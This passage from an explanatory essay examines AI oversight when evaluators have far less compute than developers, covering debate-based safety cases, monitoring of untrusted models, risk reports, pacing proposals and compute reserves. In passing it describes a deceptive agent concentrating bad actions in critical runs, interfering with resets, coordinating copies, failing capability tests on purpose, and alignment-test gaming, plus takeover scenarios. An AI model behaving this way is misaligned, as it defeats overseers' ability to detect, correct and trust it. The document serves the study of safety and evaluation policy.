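The developer needs enough compute to keep running debates and training for as long as the agent is in use. Retraining more often takes more compute but leaves less time for a change in behaviour to do damage. Buhl and colleagues regard the reasoning as straightforward and cite no experiment that tests it, but they say a real safety case would need evidence that the developer had set up the retraining properly.

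### What a 1% error rate allows

Retraining can correct an agent only after it has made mistakes, so the company must be able to afford those mistakes. A use is low-stakes if a small number of bad decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Let D be the most that one decision can cost and T the number of decisions. Buhl and colleagues give a limit on the total loss, which up to a constant factor is

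D · k · √T + D · ε′ · T

The first term is the loss from adapting to new situations, and the second is the loss from errors that remain after debate training. Suppose a bad decision wastes at most one hour of a researcher's time, k is 10 and ε′ is 1%. Over a million decisions, each term comes to 10,000 hours. Over 100 million, the total is 1.1 million hours, or about 40 seconds per decision. A company could easily accept that if the agent saves more time than it wastes. If one bad decision could destroy the company, the formula would still hold but would not be reassuring.

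Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in one run and each has an independent 1% chance of being bad. It will take about ten bad actions on average, and the chance that it takes at least one is 99.996%. If a single deception is disastrous, the chance of disaster exceeds 50% after 69 actions. To keep that chance below 1% over the whole run, the error rate would have to be about one in 100,000.

The sketch therefore relies on a setting in which sabotage takes at least Z bad actions to succeed, where Z is large. The table shows the chance that a 1,000-action run contains at least Z bad actions when the average is ten. The last column gives the highest possible chance if bad actions can cluster in particular runs.

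| Bad actions needed (Z) | Independent errors | Errors that cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.996% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 50% |
| 30 | 1 in 5 million | 33% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 10% |

The columns differ so much because an average of ten bad actions per run is compatible with a third of runs containing 30 and the rest containing none. A deceptive agent could behave well most of the time and save its errors for the runs that matter. Buhl and colleagues partly allow for this by assuming that every error does as much damage as possible. But their argument holds only if the error rate also holds within each run, which an average over many runs doesn't show.

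They reset the datacentre so that errors cannot accumulate across runs. But they acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that its copies might coordinate without communicating because the copies reason alike.

As a further safeguard, a version of the model trained as a checker debates the finished paper several times, and developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper has an independent 50% chance of surviving each debate, about one in 1,000 will survive ten. But developers would also discard about 40% of sound papers that pass each debate 95% of the time. Extra debates also give little protection against a false paper that exploits a bias the judges share.

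Buhl and colleagues say that the third and fourth claims fail in high-stakes uses. One idea for extending the argument is to have the agent propose many candidate actions and apply methods like online training to them before it acts, but they are far from confident that this would work.

### Google DeepMind's plan for a widening gap

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for AI systems as capable as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They write that supervising a system more capable than its overseer is difficult, and gets harder as the gap widens. Their plan therefore uses AI to help with supervision, which they call amplified oversight. The developer trains the model with this improved oversight, and works out which tasks need oversight for the model to behave well on the others.

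Amplified oversight still needs a judge who can make use of the help. The debate experiments suggest that judges need a minimum level of ability, but that level seems to depend on the task and on what the judge can check, so a developer would have to measure it for each use.

The plan also assumes that general capability will not jump suddenly if compute and research effort increase gradually. Developers could then test their methods on each new model and find mistaken assumptions before the gap between models and their overseers grows much larger. Shah and colleagues place no limit on how fast capability grows in calendar time, because AI may speed up its own development. The assumption is less reassuring when a developer increases its training compute a hundredfold in one step.

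If training fails to produce an aligned model, the plan's second line of defence is for the developer to treat the model as an untrusted insider, restricting what it can reach and monitoring what it does. Shah and colleagues expect more capable AI to improve monitoring, but more capable models may also be harder to monitor. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in pre-release tests, several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

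Shah and colleagues also describe a way to test safeguards against attackers who can put in much more effort than the testers. The developer gives its testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version of them. An evaluator with little compute could ask for similar advantages, though it is hard to know how large an advantage would make up for a given gap in compute.

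### Low risk because of limited capability

Companies still rely heavily on the argument that their models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight claims about misalignment, the first of which is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also claims that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from more limited misalignment. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

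METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

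The reviewers had little evidence for checking the report's claims because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted their review, although it made no redactions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic also shared extensive private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought that the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

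Arguing that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited requires tasks that the model fails, and such tasks become harder to find as models improve. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, relying partly on trends from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. This kind of evidence would be much less reliable for a model that improved faster than the trend.

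A compute gap also makes a model's failures on tests less informative. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 100 attempts. An evaluator who has enough compute for only ten attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing only failures. Someone who runs the model 1,000 times will almost certainly see at least one success. A model might also fail on purpose, and a weaker evaluator may not be able to tell.

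When a developer can no longer argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous, it has to rely on safeguards and alignment, which METR gave less weight in Anthropic's argument. Methods for assessing alignment are also immature. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled ways to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests.

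The timing of these arguments is another weakness. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for justifying a system after its developers have built it. In older safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues is closer to that practice, because it determines how the developer trains and continues to supervise the agent.

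### What theory could add

Irving, who co-wrote the sketch, doubts that testing today's models will be enough. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said good behaviour in models below human level may not carry over to systems whose work people can no longer check. DeepMind's plan relies on gradual progress to reveal problems in time, even as oversight gets harder. But Irving thinks behaviour could change suddenly at about the point where human supervision stops working, even if capability rises smoothly.

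Irving compares this with training a Go program against an opponent of fixed strength. The program learns tricks that beat that opponent and then loses badly to a stronger one. Google DeepMind's poor results from training against a fixed critic are consistent with this. Irving also says that today's models become less accurate after a couple of turns of adversarial argument, so experiments with them may miss problems that would appear in long debates.

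Mistakes in alignment may also be impossible to correct. Irving imagines that 20% of new models turn out weak because of a training mistake, and another 20% try to take over because of an alignment mistake. A developer can retrain a weak model, but may get no second chance after a takeover. If each generation has a 20% chance of an alignment failure, the chance of getting through five generations without one is about 33%.

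Irving therefore wants researchers to write simple mathematical models of AI systems far beyond human ability, and to prove which supervision methods work in them. He says that no current method has such a proof, even in a toy setting, if the modeled AI uses powerful heuristics that it cannot fully explain. A proof that a method fails could also be useful, because it would show developers which methods to avoid or give governments a reason to slow down.

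Resolution, the research organisation that Irving co-founded in 2026, aims to prove asymptotic guarantees, meaning that a training method brings the chance of unsafe behaviour down to a tolerable level if the developer uses enough data and training time. Such guarantees exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't expect to prove them for neural networks. It plans instead to make assumptions about training, prove guarantees under them, and bring real training as close to the assumptions as it can. Resolution also warns that debate is useless if practical training cannot reach the safe way of playing. The first claim in the safety case is that training does reach it.

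Irving concedes that the companies may be right to rely on experiments, which have worked well for them so far. The history of debate partly supports their view, because researchers discovered obfuscated arguments through experiments and developed the theory afterwards. But those researchers were looking for ways debate could fail, and they used skilled human debaters because AI systems then could not argue well enough. Irving wants more small experiments of this kind, designed to reproduce problems that today's models are still too weak to show.

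## Proposals to let the compute gap govern evaluation and release

Governments and AI companies have to decide how to test and release models before research on oversight is finished. Some proposals would keep the compute gap between overseer and model small, some would give overseers more compute, time or access, and others would base the rules on something other than compute.

One way to compare these proposals is to imagine an evaluator with a hundredth of the developer's compute. None of the proposals covers that case, so any conclusion about it is an inference from what they do cover.

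### Small steps from one model to the next

Rohin Shah, lead author of Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, favours small steps between models because they make oversight easier. In an online discussion of debate, he wrote that he didn't expect a gap so large that a judge could never understand the debaters' concepts, even with unlimited time and explanation. But he added that he would still want to "bootstrap alignment" by overseeing each model with a slightly weaker one, so that the gap between judge and debaters stays fairly small.

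Another participant in that discussion replied that even a slightly larger model could behave very differently, because parts of a model may switch abruptly from one way of working to another as it improves. A third participant suggested creating the missing intermediate steps artificially. Developers would train one strong model, weaken it by adding noise to its internal signals, and then reduce the noise a little at a time. This would give the overseer a series of gradually stronger systems to practise on. These systems couldn't be trusted as overseers themselves, though, because a weakened copy of a deceptive model may still be deceptive.

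Even if the steps are small, errors multiply along the chain, and extra steps help only when the contest favours the overseer.

A bill in the US Congress could put a legal limit on step size. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would give new powers to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. CAISI could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs they use to develop them. Compute is one such input. Hashim and colleagues see this mainly as a way to control the speed of AI development, and say it would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

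Limits of this kind apply to the gap between a developer's successive models, which may differ from the gap an outside evaluator faces. If each generation takes ten times as much training compute as the last, an evaluator with a hundredth of the developer's compute could train only a model two generations behind. If each takes three times as much, the evaluator would be about four generations behind. Smaller steps therefore don't help this evaluator unless the developer lends it the previous model. The evaluator would then be one generation behind, but it would have to trust a model the developer built.

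### A wait before a new model helps build the next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes a law that would make companies wait before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. The wait would initially be perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could make it much longer.

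Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. In September he had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. That argument is about time, whereas Shah is concerned with whether an overseer can understand a stronger system, which a waiting period doesn't guarantee. A developer could wait 90 days and then take a very large step, or take many small steps in quick succession under a rule that limited only their size.

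Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the delay as an experiment. Staff can still use the new model for safety and security work during those two weeks, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. The company also put off pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

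Critics mostly object that the delay is too short to matter. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because a company would continue its research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

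*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The six-week delay to pretraining would gain only two or three days. These estimates are fairly close to those of Gould and Bostock, but both sets come from the same group's modelling, so neither is independent confirmation of the other. They are also medians of very wide ranges.

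Lifland supports the waiting period but would make it longer. He would rather cap the compute that companies may use for AI research, and he thinks it would be best to pause that research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. He argues that making superintelligent AI safe may take many years of work, far longer than the US lead over China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

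The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher about Anthropic's 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models are needed once self-improvement takes off, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

A waiting period gives some help to an evaluator with little compute, which can make up for slow machines by running them longer. With a hundredth of the developer's compute, it can do in 14 days what the developer's full capacity could do in about three and a half hours. In 60 days it can do about 14 hours' worth, and in 90 days about 22. That may be plenty for ordinary tests, because a developer would never devote all its machines to testing. But the waiting period would end after a fixed number of days, whether or not the evaluator had finished. To protect this evaluator, a rule would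 have to extend the wait until particular tests were complete.

### Enough compute, time and access for evaluators

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, already covers what evaluators need. A developer that signs the safety chapter, which covers models that could pose systemic risks, agrees to give evaluation teams adequate compute, including enough for long runs and repeats, along with adequate time, staff and access to the model. It must also normally bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

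The code leaves "adequate" to judgement and sets no ratio between the evaluator's compute and the developer's. An evaluator with a hundredth of the developer's compute could object that it doesn't have enough, but could not cite a figure in the code to support this.

American proposals emphasise access more. Amodei wants the law to require testing by government agencies or organisations they license. He also wants evaluators working inside each company, with roughly an employee's access, to check whether its safety practices work as described. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. The SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use and before release. Two other bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organisations. All three would let the government block dangerous models,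 and none was law in early December 2026.

The main argument for working inside the company is that outsiders see only what it chooses to show them. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) notes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". METR changed its view of Anthropic's monitoring because of examples that were missing from the public version of the company's risk report. Testing before internal use also matters because a model that helps with research inside a company can do damage long before its release.

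Lifland supports testing and embedded evaluators, but warns that the science of risk assessment is so immature that decisions to block a model will depend on contested judgements. This is the most serious difficulty with acting on test results and evaluators' findings, and giving evaluators more access doesn't supply the missing methods. Lifland still thinks the government should have the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Those powers would start almost at once, but timing is still a problem because most of the Act's other measures would take 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues.

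### When money is the bottleneck

A recent test of hacking ability suggests that evaluators may run short of other things before money. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

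The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, and all 12 runs together cost around $2,000. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, experts spent five months building the test network, and AISI had expected it to remain unsolved for some time. AISI now needs a harder test to find the limits of these models, and people who can build one are much scarcer than the money for a run.

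Access also mattered. AISI ran the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off, which the public can't do. An evaluator with a huge budget but an ordinary account might have seen only refusals and learned little about what the models could do if somebody got around the safeguards.

Money becomes the main constraint when an evaluator wants to show that a model can't do something, because a few failures prove very little. The table shows how many runs a model must fail, with no successes, before an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its chance of success on any one run is below a given level. The costs assume $168 a run.

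| Chance of success to rule out | Failed runs needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | $4,900 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $50,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $503,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $5.0 million |

A developer with $5 million to spend on this test could rule out a success rate above 1 in 10,000, while an evaluator with $50,000 could rule out only a rate above 1 in 100. If criminals could then run the model thousands of times, the evaluator's result would give almost no reassurance. The true costs are probably higher, because a failing run may continue to its time limit. The table also assumes that the model is trying to succeed.

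The evaluator also has to decide how much compute to allow for each attempt. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes an AISI estimate from February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks AI systems could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The estimate is specific to that limit, because a model might complete longer tasks with more tokens. An evaluator with 250 million tokens can make either 100 attempts at that limit or one attempt a hundred times as long, while a developer with a hundred times as much compute can do both.

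An evaluator with a hundredth of the compute can still discover dangerous abilities, especially common ones, if it has good tests and full access. It is much less able to certify that a model lacks them. A rule that made release depend on such a certificate would need to specify how many attempts the evaluator must make and how long they must be, and the developer might then have to supply the machines.

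### A reserved share of the developer's compute

The best-known promise to reserve compute for safety came from OpenAI. In July 2023 it committed 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. In May 2024 the company dissolved the team responsible. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never provided the promised compute and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said when he resigned that it had sometimes struggled to get compute.

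In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues proposed more broadly that large technology companies and public funders put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. That target covers all spending, not just compute, so meeting it would not by itself guarantee that anyone had enough compute to check a particular model.

Anthropic's steps in November 2026 set aside staff and time for safety work. Parekh reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved from teams that improve capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following. The voluntary steps he lists do not include reserving a share of compute for safety. The closest is the 14-day wait, which lets safety researchers use a new model before capability researchers may use it for their own work.

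A reserve is attractive because oversight grows with the system it oversees. A fixed safety budget, however generous at first, falls further behind every time a developer buys more chips. A reserve also protects safety work when that work competes with products that earn money, which is apparently where OpenAI's promise failed.

How large the reserve should be depends on how expensive it is to check the work. If checking costs a fraction *v* of what it cost to produce, then checking everything takes a share of

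v / (1 + v)

of the developer's total compute. When checking costs as much as producing, the developer has to reserve half. A reserve of 20% is enough when checking costs a quarter as much, and about 1% is enough when it costs a hundredth as much. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater has to run roughly as many steps as the argument in dispute, but checking a solution can be far cheaper than finding it. Prover-estimator debate may need more compute on the honest side than on the other, and so a reserve of more than half.

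An overseer with a hundredth of the model's compute could therefore check every piece of work only if each check took at most a hundredth of the compute used to produce the work. For other tasks, it could check a random sample. If checking takes as much compute as producing, the overseer can check about one piece in 100, and a model would have to cheat about 300 times before the overseer had a 95% chance of checking at least one of the bad pieces. Sampling may be good enough when each piece can do little harm, but not when a single one could cause a disaster.

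A reserve could help an outside evaluator more directly if the developer let the evaluator use the reserved machines. A 20% reserve would reduce the evaluator's disadvantage from a hundredfold to fourfold. But the evaluator would have to run its tests on computers that the developer controls, and the model under test might already be in use on the same systems.

The hardest part would be deciding what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer in some ways and also makes it a better product, so a company could reach almost any target by relabelling work it already does. The share could also shrink as the company grows. OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, but if a company's compute tripled every year, 20% of the original amount would be less than 1% of the total after three years. A rule would have to define the share in terms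 of current compute, and somebody outside the company would have to audit it.

### Rules based on something other than compute

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has capabilities that could create systemic risk. Such a threshold is appealing because a regulator can apply it from the developer's records before anyone has tested the model.

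A threshold of this kind becomes less useful as training methods improve. Suppose the training compute needed for some dangerous ability falls threefold each year. If a model with that ability takes 10²⁵ operations to train today, an equally capable one would take about a ninth of that in two years, which would put it well below the threshold. The price of running a model at a given level of performance has been falling much faster than that, although prices can fall for reasons other than reduced compute.

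Compute is also a poor guide to how well oversight will work. In experiments, models differed widely in how easily they yielded to a stronger model that was lying, and judges differed widely in how well they used a critic's objections. A regulator that knew only the compute ratio would miss these differences. It could instead require the developer to test its actual overseer against its actual model.

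However, the evaluator with a hundredth of the compute will find a rule based on capability harder to enforce than one based on compute. It can count the operations in a training run from records, without running anything. Measuring capability requires tests and repeated attempts, which are the work that its limited compute restricts most. This is a reason to use compute to decide which models get a thorough evaluation, and the results of that evaluation to decide what happens next.

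In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will do more to set the pace of AI's effects. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. A resilient society can absorb attacks and mistakes, whichever model causes them, for example because hospitals have secure software and backups. Building resilience doesn't require anyone to predict what a particular model will do, so an evaluator's lack of compute matters much less.

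The Zero Energy test is an argument for resilience and a warning about its limits. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. AI can help them do this. Anthropic used its own models to find many of the more than 18,000 security problems it fixed in its systems. But Zero Energy already followed good security practice, and the fastest run broke into it for about $50. Defenders will need more than standard precautions, and may need models about as strong as the attackers'. The compute gap would then reappear between attackers and defenders.

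Legal liability is another approach that requires little work from the evaluator. The SAFE AI Act draft would hold developers responsible for unintended actions that their models take against other people. A developer would then have a financial reason to look for problems itself, using a hundred times as much compute as the evaluator has. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law alongside new regulation. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that liability is vital but says it isn't enough on its own because "the incentives do not line up". A company can't lose more than it owns, however much damage its model does, and a court can award damages only after the harm has happened.
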